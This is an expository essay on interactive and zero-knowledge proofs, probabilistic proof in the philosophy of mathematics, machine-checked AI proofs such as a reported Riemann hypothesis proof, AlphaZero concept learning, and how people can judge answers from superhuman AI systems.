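
The verifier must work quickly, in polynomial time, but the prover may have unlimited computing power. The soundness condition applies to every possible prover, including one far more powerful than the verifier.

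### Adding up without doing the addition

The most important example is the sum-check protocol. Suppose the prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y add up to 10 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The claim is true, since the four values are 0, 3, 1 and 6. Both sides calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

1. The prover sends 4X + 3, claiming that this is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 10.
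2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. Since 4 × 5 + 3 = 23, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 23.
3. The prover sends 13Y + 5, claiming that this is g(5, Y). The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 5 and 18, and confirms that they add up to 23.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and gets 13 × 7 + 5 = 96.
5. The verifier calculates g(5, 7) directly from the formula. It is 70 + 5 + 21 = 96, so the verifier accepts.

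Each round removes one variable, until the verifier only has to calculate g at a single point. The variables never take the random values 5 and 7 in the original sum, but the protocol still works because g is a polynomial and can be evaluated there too.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 11. The correct line, 4X + 3, would fail at once, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. The prover has to send a different line, such as 5X + 3, which gives 3 + 8 = 11. But two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at X = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover has to defend another false claim. If the verifier picks 5, for example, the prover must show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 28, when it is really 23. The prover can pass the next check with another false line, 18Y + 5, since 5 + 23 = 28. But if the verifier then picks 7, the line gives 131, which is 30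 modulo 101, while g(5, 7) is 96, so the verifier rejects the claim.

A cheating prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection in each of the two rounds, so the soundness error is at most 2/101, or about 2%. Katz states in *ZK Proofs* that, in general, the error is at most the sum of the polynomial's degrees in each variable, divided by the number of values the verifier can pick from. This is because two low-degree polynomials are "either identical or different almost everywhere" (*SUMCHECK Quickie*, 2023).

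Adding four terms directly is easier than running this protocol, but for a polynomial in 100 variables the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms and the protocol takes only 100 rounds. If the degree in each variable is at most 2 and the verifier picks each random value from about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, the chance of accepting a false sum is below 2⁻²⁴⁸.

The prover must not be able to predict the random numbers. If the prover knew in advance that the verifier would pick 5, they could falsely claim a sum of 11 and send 60X + 26. This line passes the check, because its values at 0 and 1 are 26 and 86, which add up to 112, or 11 modulo 101. At 5 it gives 326, which is 23 modulo 101, the same as the correct line. The prover could then answer honestly from there on, and the verifier would be certain to accept the false sum.

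### From sums to long computations

Many claims can be rewritten as claims about sums. For example, Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue makes some Pythagorean triple all one colour. To turn this into a sum, we give each number a variable that is 1 for red and 0 for blue. For a triple with variables x, y and z, the expression 1 − xyz is 0 if all three are red and 1 otherwise, and 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z) does the same for blue. The product of these expressions over all triples is 1 if the colouring avoids single-colour triples and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem is therefore equivalent to the claim that this product adds up to 0 over all 2^7,825 colourings.

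In 7,825 rounds, a verifier could check that the total is 0, working modulo a prime larger than 2^7,825 so that a positive total can't look like 0. A laptop could easily do the verifier's part, but the prover's is much harder. *The multivariate sumcheck protocol* notes that the prover's work is only a constant factor more than computing the sum, but this sum has 2^7,825 terms. The SAT solver used shortcuts to show in two days that the total is 0, but they don't obviously help with the partial sums that arise when a variable takes a value other than 0 or 1, such as 5.

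Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed the sum-check method around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. This means that the claims that have interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A verifier can therefore test the result of such a computation even if they could never carry it out or read a record of it.

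The method works only if the verifier knows the rules of the computation well enough to turn them into a polynomial. Every problem that a quantum computer can solve quickly has an interactive proof, because PSPACE includes all such problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a new result by Adam Bouland and colleagues showing that this is no longer true when the computation may consult a suitable black box, whose answers both sides can obtain but whose workings neither can inspect.

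### Several provers, and proofs to read in a few places

A verifier can check even more by questioning two provers who can't talk to each other, much as a detective questions suspects separately. A lone prover can adapt each answer to the earlier questions, but a second prover who hears only one of those questions doesn't know which answers its own must agree with. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that verifiers with several provers can test every claim in a class called NEXP, a result known as MIP = NEXP. These are the claims that have an ordinary proof of at most exponential length, so a statement a few pages long might have a proof too long to fit in the observable universe.

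The same ideas led to probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier tests by reading only a few places. Spot checks easily miss a single wrong step in a long ordinary proof. The PCP theorem, from 1992, states that any formal proof can be rewritten so that spot checks work, with only a polynomial increase in length. The verifier picks places at random and reads a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. If the statement has no proof of the original length, the verifier rejects any supposed proof at least half the time, and a hundred independent checks reduce the chance of missing the error to at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The rewriting encodes the proof using low-degree polynomials, so that any error affects a large part of the text.

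People who rely on such a spot check also rely on the theorem behind it. Fortnow (2026) admits in *Reading Messy Proofs* to giving up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, even after hearing its authors give talks on it. Irit Dinur later found a simpler proof. The error bound for sum-check is much easier to follow, since its proof mostly repeats the argument about two lines meeting in one point.

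### Convincing someone without telling them why

In the ball example, Ann becomes convinced that the colours differ without learning what they are. She could have written a record of the conversation herself, because Ben only tells her whether she swapped the balls, which she already knew. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff used this idea to define a zero-knowledge proof. The verifier learns only that the claim is true, in the sense that they could have produced a convincing imitation of the exchange without the prover.

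Under a standard cryptographic assumption, every statement with an ordinary proof of reasonable length also has a zero-knowledge proof. Someone with a Lean proof of a famous conjecture could convince others that Lean's kernel would accept it, without revealing any of the proof. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that mathematicians have begun to hide results in zero-knowledge proofs. Bischoff also describes how Google kept a major quantum-computing result secret to prevent misuse, and how this backfired.

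### Why this doesn't settle chess

Shipman hoped that interactive proofs would bring chess closer to mathematics, and they partly do for generalized chess, which is played on boards of every size. James Storer proved in 1983 that if a rule limits the length of games to some polynomial in the size of the board, deciding who wins from a given position is PSPACE-complete. That means it is in PSPACE and is as hard as any other problem there. So a powerful enough prover could convince a fast verifier of any position's game value.

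Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that without a limit on moves, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which makes it one of the hardest that a computer can solve in exponential time. Most complexity theorists believe that such problems are outside PSPACE, in which case a single prover isn't enough. Two provers are enough because they can prove any true claim in NEXP, which includes all of EXPTIME.

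Real chess has one board size, so these classifications don't strictly apply to it, but a verifier could still use the methods. The fifty-move rule keeps every game under about 6,400 moves a side. Even if the protocol needed a billion short exchanges, an ordinary computer could do the verifier's part.

But nobody could play the prover. To answer correctly, an honest prover would need the results of the whole backward computation, which is far too long for any machine to finish. Being extremely good at chess wouldn't help, because most of the verifier's questions would be about the values of a polynomial at random points that don't correspond to chess positions.

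A verifier could ask about actual chess instead, by playing random moves for Black while the prover plays White and tries to win. But the verifier would then usually fail to catch a false claim. If Black could save the game only by finding the only correct move twenty times in a row, with thirty legal moves each time, a random player would succeed about once in 3.5 × 10²⁹ games. In sum-check, by contrast, one false term makes the prover's claim false in almost every later round.

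A proof that gives only one player's strategy could be much shorter than the full table, and short enough to check, but a prover would first have to find it.

### Provers that can do the work

Someone with enough computing power to carry out a computation often also has enough to prove that they did it correctly. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces how researchers moved from early interactive proofs through sum-check to the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, which works backwards through a computation one layer at a time. More recent systems, called zk-SNARKs, put the whole exchange into one short message that anybody can check, and they can also keep the prover's data secret.

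To make proofs shorter, some systems give up part of the soundness guarantee. ZKProof (2020) explains that sum-check alone doesn't produce short enough proofs for many purposes, so researchers combined it with cryptographic commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that the prover fixes an answer before learning the question and can't change it later. But this works only if certain mathematical problems are too hard for the prover to solve. Cryptographers therefore call these systems arguments rather than proofs, because a prover with enough computing power or a good enough new idea could use them to "prove" something false.

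Because no verifier is present, a public scrambling function usually generates the random questions from the prover's messages. A cheating prover can then try different messages until it gets favourable questions. At the small example's error of 2/101, this would take about fifty attempts, so real systems need an error small enough to make this search impractical.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system of this kind, FlashProve, that would let a company commit to an AI model and then prove that each response came from it. Users could then detect whether the company had secretly substituted a cheaper model, but they couldn't use the proof to check whether the response was true.

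These protocols require exact numbers, but neural networks normally use rounded arithmetic. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, describes a version in which the verifier accepts small discrepancies. The chance of missing a false claim then depends on how large the error is compared with the tolerance, whereas in the exact protocol an error of 1 is as easy to catch as an error of a million.

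### Do mathematicians have a good reason to say no?

The Miller–Rabin test can give strong evidence that a number is prime, with a known chance of error, but mathematicians don't accept it as a proof. Fallis calls such procedures probabilistic proofs, and has argued since 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject them. The philosopher Neil Tennant wrote that such evidence was simply inferior to deduction. Fallis replied in *More on probabilistic proof* (1998) that some probabilistic methods were on a par with ordinary proofs.

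His strategy was to take each advantage that people claim for ordinary proofs and find accepted proofs that lack it. Easwaran summarises the main cases:

- **Understanding.** Many published proofs explain very little, and journals still accept them if they are the first to establish an interesting result.
- **Certainty.** The classification of finite simple groups runs to about 10,000 pages and almost certainly contains invalid steps. A few more random bases can make a primality test more reliable than that.
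- **A guarantee if nobody slips up.** A correct deduction guarantees its conclusion, while a correctly run Miller–Rabin test can still be unlucky. But many accepted proofs leave out steps, so they don't contain such a guarantee either. When Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem, he only sketched its proof.
- **A priori justification.** Long proofs depend on paper, blackboards and computers. If that doesn't stop them from giving a priori knowledge, it is hard to see why Miller–Rabin shouldn't give it too.

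Fallis (2002) asks in *What Do Mathematicians Want?* which goals could make the rejection reasonable, and suspects there may be none.

The reply about omitted steps seems the weakest. A specialist can usually fill a gap in a proof and so guarantee its conclusion, but adding detail to a test that used fifty random bases would not make it a deduction.

Easwaran accepted all of Fallis's replies for the sake of argument and proposed a different advantage, which he called transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced by considering its steps, without trusting the author or knowing how the author found them. Ordinary proofs are transferable even with a few gaps, but a primality test is not, because the reader has to trust that the author picked the bases at random.

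An author could truthfully report that the composite number 91 passed the test with bases 9, 10, 12, 16, 17 and 22, and a reader could confirm every calculation. A composite number has at most a one in 4,096 chance of passing six tests with random bases, but that bound doesn't apply here because these bases weren't chosen at random. They are the six smallest bases after 1 that make 91 look prime.

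Easwaran considered fixing a public list of bases, perhaps from the digits of π, so that authors couldn't choose them. But authors could still choose a number to suit the list. François Arnault did something similar in 1995, when he constructed a 397-digit composite number that passes the test with every base below 307. The mathematical software Maple, which tested only a few fixed bases, reported that it was prime.

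One could instead calculate the bases from the number itself with a public scrambling function, as zk-SNARKs do with their questions. An author could still search for a composite number that passes, but with fifty bases they would have to try at least 2¹⁰⁰ numbers on average. The result would be nearly transferable, but readers would have to assume that the scrambling function has no exploitable pattern.

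The simplest remedy is for readers to rerun the test with their own random bases, which takes a moment. Easwaran replied that this gives them new evidence, not the author's proof. In *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, Jackson (2009) rejects parts of Easwaran's definition of transferability and argues that randomized arguments are transferable under any suitable definition. Fallis responded in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that the community's goals matter, but that transferability doesn't explain mathematicians' complete rejection of probabilistic proofs.

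Jackson and Fallis seem to be right about Miller–Rabin. A reader who has run the test no longer has to take the author's word for the result, and it matters little whether we call the reader's run the same proof. Easwaran left open whether mathematicians should accept results that are easy to replicate. But his objection is much stronger against interactive proofs, because a reader can't repeat the questions without access to the prover. In the zero-knowledge case, a record of the exchange gives no one else evidence for the claim, since the verifier could have made it up.

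### Is an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ small enough for knowledge?

A chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is slightly smaller than the chance of winning five million-ticket lotteries in a row with one ticket in each. Other errors are far more likely. An hour-long calculation on Lam's Cray had about one chance in a thousand of containing an undetected error, even if the method was entirely deductive. A quick random test can therefore be more reliable in practice than a long deterministic one.

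But a high probability may not be enough for knowledge. Most philosophers deny that someone with one ticket in a fair lottery knows, before the draw, that it will lose, however many tickets there are. Hamami argues in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* (2022) that anyone who says we can know a theorem from a probabilistic proof alone must also say we can know that a lottery ticket will lose. If I know from the test that n is prime, I can infer that I didn't draw fifty misleading bases for a composite number, which sounds much like knowing that I didn't draw the winning ticket.

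Easwaran points out that the ticket holder, whose evidence is that the lottery has a million tickets and one winner, would have exactly the same evidence if their ticket were about to win. With a primality test, by contrast, the evidence would almost certainly have been different if the number had been composite, because some base would have shown that it was composite. In this respect the test is more like reading the lottery results in a newspaper. People ordinarily count that as a way of knowing that they lost, even though misprints may be more common than winning tickets.

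On this view, someone who has run the test with fifty random bases knows the number is prime. It is reasonable to count this as knowledge, though it is partly empirical because it depends on how the bases were actually chosen. The same goes for someone who has questioned a prover through a well-designed interactive proof.

The test still differs from an ordinary proof in how it can fail. When Dehn's argument failed, Kneser could find the place where it went wrong. But if fifty bases all happened to be misleading, every calculation would be correct, and rechecking them would not reveal a mistake. The only remedy would be to pick new bases, each of which would have at least three chances in four of showing that the number is composite.

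## What is missing when we know that something is true but not why?

Someone who has tested a number with fifty random bases knows that it is prime, but can say very little about why. Few people care why a particular 1,000-digit number is prime, but people do care about the Riemann hypothesis. A few days after Alpöge released the machine-checked proof, Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as McBurnett reports.

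### Is it a proof?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematics has not gained a proof in the sense that matters. For most of history, they write, people could prove a new theorem only if they grasped the ideas that make it true. They could share those ideas, and each reader could then check the argument without relying on anybody's word. De Toffoli and Duede think a proof must be intelligible and shareable for readers to be able to check it this way.

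According to Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, David Hilbert defined a proof about a century ago as a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. This definition doesn't mention readers. Lean's rules differ in detail, but the 17 million lines are clearly a proof in this sense.

Much of this dispute is over terminology. Both sides can agree that several kernels accepted the code and that nobody could explain it on the day of its release. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recalls that in 1978 Haken proposed calling the full sequence of logical steps the "proof" and the version people read the "demonstration". Haken said a computer could print the proof of the four-colour theorem on perhaps 30,000 pages, but he asked who wanted to see it.

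Whether people know the theorem is a separate question. Duede and Davey had argued that people can know a theorem once a transparent checker has accepted a formal proof, even if they have no idea how the system found it. That is consistent with the newer article only if people can know a theorem without having an intelligible proof of it. They can, since most people who know that π is irrational have no such proof. The Riemann hypothesis case was unusual because no expert had the explanation either.

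Gamburd thinks it is crucial that people can read a proof. Ordinary trust in a colleague's theorem is like accepting a promissory note, because anyone with the training could ask to see the demonstration. If a theorem's only proof were too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime, the theorem would be more like an article of faith, accepted on the authority of the checker and the company that owns the prover.

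The comparison is unfair because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, using software that the company doesn't own. The Riemann proof also turned out to be readable, at least in Sernau's version, which would take about five weeks to read. But Gamburd is right that repeating the check doesn't provide the missing explanation. Hadari and Koberda (2026) describe the situation more exactly in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*. Once the Lean proof had been certified, mathematicians could say publicly why they accepted the theorem, but not yet why the argument works, which of its ideas matter or where else those ideas might lead.

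### What is a correct proof worth by itself?

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system. They argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do what mathematicians want from it.

Establishing a truth is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. A correct proof can establish something that nobody wants to know. For example, a program could prove 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on forever. In an earlier draft, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) add that mathematicians mainly want to understand mathematical structures, and that much of the value of proving things lies in the definitions, conjectures and techniques that people develop along the way. Failed proofs can therefore be very valuable too. Heawood used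 the colour-swapping method from Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem to prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken's program still relied on that method.

Weatherall and Wolfson conclude that merely generating correct proofs is not a contribution to mathematics. They discuss a 1999 thought experiment in which the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would end mathematics, because new concepts and methods come from the search for proofs.

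Their conclusion is right about endless sums but too strong for the Riemann hypothesis. Miller's version of the primality test, for instance, is guaranteed to be correct only if the generalized hypothesis is true, and until November 2026 its users had to state that assumption. Mathematicians had proved many other results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and they could drop the assumption from all of them before anyone understood the new proof. A "yes" from Rav's oracle could have let them do the same.

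The mathematician Terence Tao had warned in August that a verified proof of a major result might soon appear that nobody could explain. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, breaks problem solving into five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone writes it up clearly.
4. Other mathematicians absorb it and accept it.
5. It enters the textbooks, with the best proof in place of the first one.

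AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, so proofs are accumulating that haven't gone through the later ones. A public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already held dozens of AI-generated proofs, and no expert had offered to vouch for many of them. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and rewriting proofs. He also suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

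Readers may not understand why a result is true even from a well-written account. Tao observes that human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. In a very polished AI text, the hard steps can look as easy as the routine ones.

On Tao's view, a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete even if a machine has verified it. "Incomplete" seems a better word than "empty", because people can complete the proof later, and they began almost immediately. According to McBurnett, by the end of November Rubinstein had added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, and Jimmie Adriazola had produced a 73-page account in which he states which steps he takes on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Thorne's talk in Cambridge drew almost more people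 than the lecture theatre could hold.

The online atlas *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into fourteen components and summarises it in three sentences. In simpler terms, the proof first establishes an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the line where the real part is ½ would make these sums sometimes exceed the limit, so there are no zeros there. The zeros that matter come in mirror-image pairs across the line, so there are none to the left either. Mathematicians understand the last two steps well, and nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the limit.

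That already explains part of why the theorem is true. Even a full explanation might not satisfy everyone. Gamburd quotes Gowers's proposal to judge AI proofs by whether their methods are surprising at first but come to seem "beautiful and natural". We probably won't know for years whether the proof of the upper limit passes this test.

### Does every truth have an explanation?

Nothing guarantees that a theorem has a proof short enough for a person to read. The argument is simple:

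1. Suppose a computer could calculate, from the length of a statement, a limit on how long its shortest proof in set theory can be, if it has one.
2. The computer could then decide whether any statement has a proof, by checking every string of symbols up to that limit.
3. Work by Alonzo Church and Turing in 1936 implies that no program can decide this for every statement, provided set theory is consistent.
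4. So no computer can calculate such a limit.

No limit that a computer could calculate from a theorem's length is long enough for a proof of every theorem. So some theorems of n symbols have no proof of 10 to the power of 10ⁿ symbols or fewer. Stronger axioms shorten some of these proofs, as they did for Boolos's inference, but the same argument applies to the stronger system. The argument doesn't show that any particular famous theorem has only long proofs. A short proof also doesn't always explain what people want to know. Nash's proof about Hex takes a few lines but doesn't show the first player how to win.

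Chess has truths that seem even harder to explain. The longest seven-piece win takes 549 moves, and nobody has stated a principle that its moves follow. A page or two of code could generate the whole tablebase, given the rules and enough time, and in one sense that code is a short explanation. But a player can't use it at the board, and players want a rule that is quick to apply as well as short.

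For chess on boards of every size, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, so no quick rule can be correct in all positions. Nobody has proved anything similar about the ordinary board, and some of its endings have simple rules, such as king and rook against king. The 549-move win may follow a principle that nobody has noticed, or there may be no better explanation than the calculation itself.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

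Some evidence suggests that people can learn from superhuman play. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns inside its neural network, although it had never seen a human game.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it preferred in a position with worse lines from the same search. They treated a combination of the network's internal values as a possible concept if it stayed higher along the preferred line than along the worse ones, or lower for a concept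 of something to avoid.

The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions, which ruled out 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because these fitted human games too well to count as new.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

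| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

This is encouraging but far from conclusive. Only four players took part, and the study counted a puzzle as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, so the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

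One puzzle shows what an explanation can look like. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakens the king, which makes a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. White is then better, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square. The grandmaster missed this idea, but any strong player can follow it. The general concept is harder to define, and the researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what this puzzle has in common with the others in its group.

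### Does losing to engines show that people don't understand chess?

Kahn, in *Chess and Antirealism*, thinks that it does, and uses this to argue for a conclusion about science:

1. The best human players can't win against the best engines.
2. If so, there is good reason to think that they don't understand how to make winning moves.
3. If they don't, there is good reason to think that our best theories about unobservable things, such as protons, are wrong.
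4. So there is good reason to think that those theories are wrong.

Kahn calls a move winning if it starts a series of moves that leads more and more inevitably to a win, even if it doesn't force one. The defence of line 2 is that if human insight led to the same moves as an engine's search, people would at least draw. People can't follow the search either, so they can't explain the engine's moves, and since those moves win, people can't explain winning moves.

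Line 2 doesn't follow, because one mistake can lose a game. Suppose a grandmaster finds a good enough move 98% of the time. The chance of doing so forty times in a row is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. A player could understand almost every position and still lose most games to an opponent that rarely makes mistakes.

Winning a game also doesn't show that an engine played winning moves, meaning moves that win against any reply. Leela has beaten grandmasters after starting without its queen, a position that is almost certainly lost, because they responded badly to its moves. If the opening position is a draw, every game that an engine wins from there also depends on its opponent's mistakes. Kahn concedes that engines may only be making "better losing moves" than people do, which leaves line 2 with very little support.

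Kahn also treats failing to find a move as failing to understand it. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study missed the best moves but could often explain afterwards what the moves were for. Similarly, most mathematicians understand many proofs that they could never have found.

Kahn considers the objection that computers also beat people at multiplying large numbers, yet nobody concludes that people don't understand multiplication. Kahn replies that even a person who could in principle do a chess engine's calculations wouldn't understand why a move wins without an explanation in terms of pieces, plans and weaknesses. This is a fair point about many moves, but some winning moves may be like the middle digit of a long product. If someone asks why that digit is 4, the only answer may be to do the multiplication, and needing to do it isn't a failure to understand.

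Kahn's support for line 3, that the universe is far more complex than chess, has a separate problem. Chess players know the rules completely and have trouble only with their consequences. A theory about protons is an attempt to find the universe's rules, which could be simple even if their consequences are not.

### How AI systems prove Euclid's theorems

Unlike chess engines, AI systems that prove theorems write down their reasons. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Each proof could use only Euclid's definitions, his assumptions and earlier propositions. The researchers then compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English edition.

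Li and colleagues measured the similarity of two proofs by dividing the number of items that both cite by the number that at least one cites. Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68 similarity with one another, but only 0.37 with Heath. About 40% of the model's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Heath's. For Proposition 5.18, a result about ratios, the human proof combines three earlier theorems, while the AI proof goes back to the definition of proportion and shares no citations with the human one. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

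The figure of 0.68 mostly reflects how closely a model resembles itself, although the researchers found the same overall pattern between different models. A second human author might also have differed a good deal from Heath. In about 68% of cases, Claude Opus followed the same route as Heath but cited it in more or less detail than he did, often naming a definition that Euclid leaves unstated. It took a different route in about 27% of cases, compared with 7% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 35% for GPT-6 Astra.

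The study didn't test whether people find these proofs harder to follow. They plausibly would, because a familiar theorem lets a reader take in many steps at once. But the proofs use material that people already know, and about half of the extra citations in the different routes were to results the human proof also depends on indirectly. The Riemann proof may be similar. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell.

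### What understanding adds

Someone who understands an argument can tell which of its mistakes matter. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents translated Masullo's rival proof into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. That number doesn't settle whether the proof can be repaired, since many of the statements may be easy to correct. More importantly, they found that the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone who could justify that step would already have proved the theorem. AI agents helped find this, but a mathematician who understands it knows where to look and can stop worrying about the misprints.

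Understanding also lets people use an idea elsewhere. Within ten days of Alpöge's release, the company Axiom had extended his method to families of number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems. Axiom needed the method, so a bare "yes" from Rav's oracle would not have helped. In chess, a tablebase shows that a king and rook beat a lone king on the ordinary board, but the general proof also covers a board twenty squares wide.

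People also need understanding to tell whether a correct answer answers the right question. Buzzard and Ellenberg could spot the missing condition in the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis because they knew that the zeta function has no meaningful value at 1. Weatherall and Wolfson quote the mathematician Yuri Manin, who thought that readers worry more about what an author means than about whether the author is right. Similarly, chess players have to know whether a tablebase accounts for the fifty-move rule before they rely on it.

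## How should people judge answers from systems that outperform them?

Someone who asks an AI system which research project to fund, or how a city should prepare for the next fifty years, cannot rely on a finished calculation the way a chess player consulting a tablebase can. The difficulty is greatest with a superhuman system, one that performs a task better than any human, because no human can judge its answers by doing the task better. What people can do instead depends on how the answer can be tested.

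| What people can test | Examples | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate that comes with the answer | A Lean proof, a completed sudoku, the factors of a large number | The certificate may answer a different question |
| An outcome that arrives later | A weather forecast, a cancer diagnosis | The next case may be harder than the earlier ones |
| A contest against rivals | A chess engine's play | All the rivals may share a weakness |
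| None of these | Advice about the next fifty years, a judgement about which research matters | People have only the answer and the arguments for it |

The same system can give answers that have to be checked in different ways. Anyone can check a chess engine's mate in four by going through the moves, but people can test its evaluation that an opening slightly favours White only by playing games and seeing who tends to win.

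### When checking is easier than producing

Judging an answer sometimes takes less work than producing it, and sometimes as much or more. Wei gives examples of each in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Solving a sudoku takes much longer than checking the solution, but adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the total. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

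How easily people can check an answer can also depend on what the answer is. If a system reports that a large number is not prime and gives two factors, one multiplication confirms it. If it reports that the number is prime, there are no such factors to multiply, so people need another way to check. Similarly, Heule, Kullmann and Marek's colouring was easy to check, but their proof that a longer one is impossible filled 200 terabytes.

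Quick checks often cover only some of what people care about, which makes one of Wei's examples less convincing. A website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, and Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether strangers can read private messages.

Preparation can make checking easier. A teacher with an answer key can mark a competition problem at a glance, and a programmer with a good set of test cases can check new code without reading it. But nobody can write an answer key for a question that is beyond every human.

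Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, systems will usually become superhuman first at tasks that are easy to check. Their impressive track records will then come mostly from tasks where people have the least need to rely on them, because they can check the answers themselves.

### What a track record supports

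In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended trusting computer simulations that nobody can check step by step. Their view, computational reliabilism, applies Goldman's reliabilism to computer methods. They listed four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable: tests of the program against known solutions and measurements, checks that the result holds under small changes in the assumptions, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert knowledge.

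Doctors often judge a treatment by its results. Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem* that people have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over seventy years, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Its results justify prescribing it. Duede and Davey allowed that a good record can support trust in a neural network in the same way.

A system's track record covers particular cases, and the next question may not resemble them. Suppose a system answered 1,000 questions and got 95% right overall, but 99% of the 900 easy ones and only 59% of the 100 hard ones. People who consult it only when they are stuck will mostly ask hard questions, so 59% is the relevant figure for them. The record may also leave out the hardest questions, because nobody could find out whether the answers were right.

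Dividing a system's record by question difficulty helps people judge its answers to harder questions. If accuracy stays at 99% from the easiest questions to the hardest ones people can score, they can reasonably expect good answers to slightly harder questions. That expectation is much less reasonable if accuracy has already begun to fall, or if the new questions differ in kind. For example, a system with an excellent record on six-month forecasts has no record on fifty-year forecasts, which people can't score until fifty years after they are made.

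Knowing how the system works also helps. Someone who understands an addition program can see why it will handle twelve-digit numbers if it handles six-digit ones. With a neural network, people often don't know which differences between cases affect its accuracy.

A system with a perfect record may still make rare mistakes. One that is wrong in 1 of every 300 cases on average has about a 5% chance of getting 900 in a row right. That hardly matters for film recommendations, but 900 correct answers are not nearly enough to justify trusting a system when one mistake could destroy a power grid.

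### Why rankings work for chess and not for medicine

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines trying to measure chess programs in 1970. Researchers could have asked grandmasters to grade each program's moves, and for decades the grades would have matched the programs' real strength. By the late 1990s this method would have begun to fail, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win, and grandmasters would eventually have given the best engines lower grades for playing better than they could.

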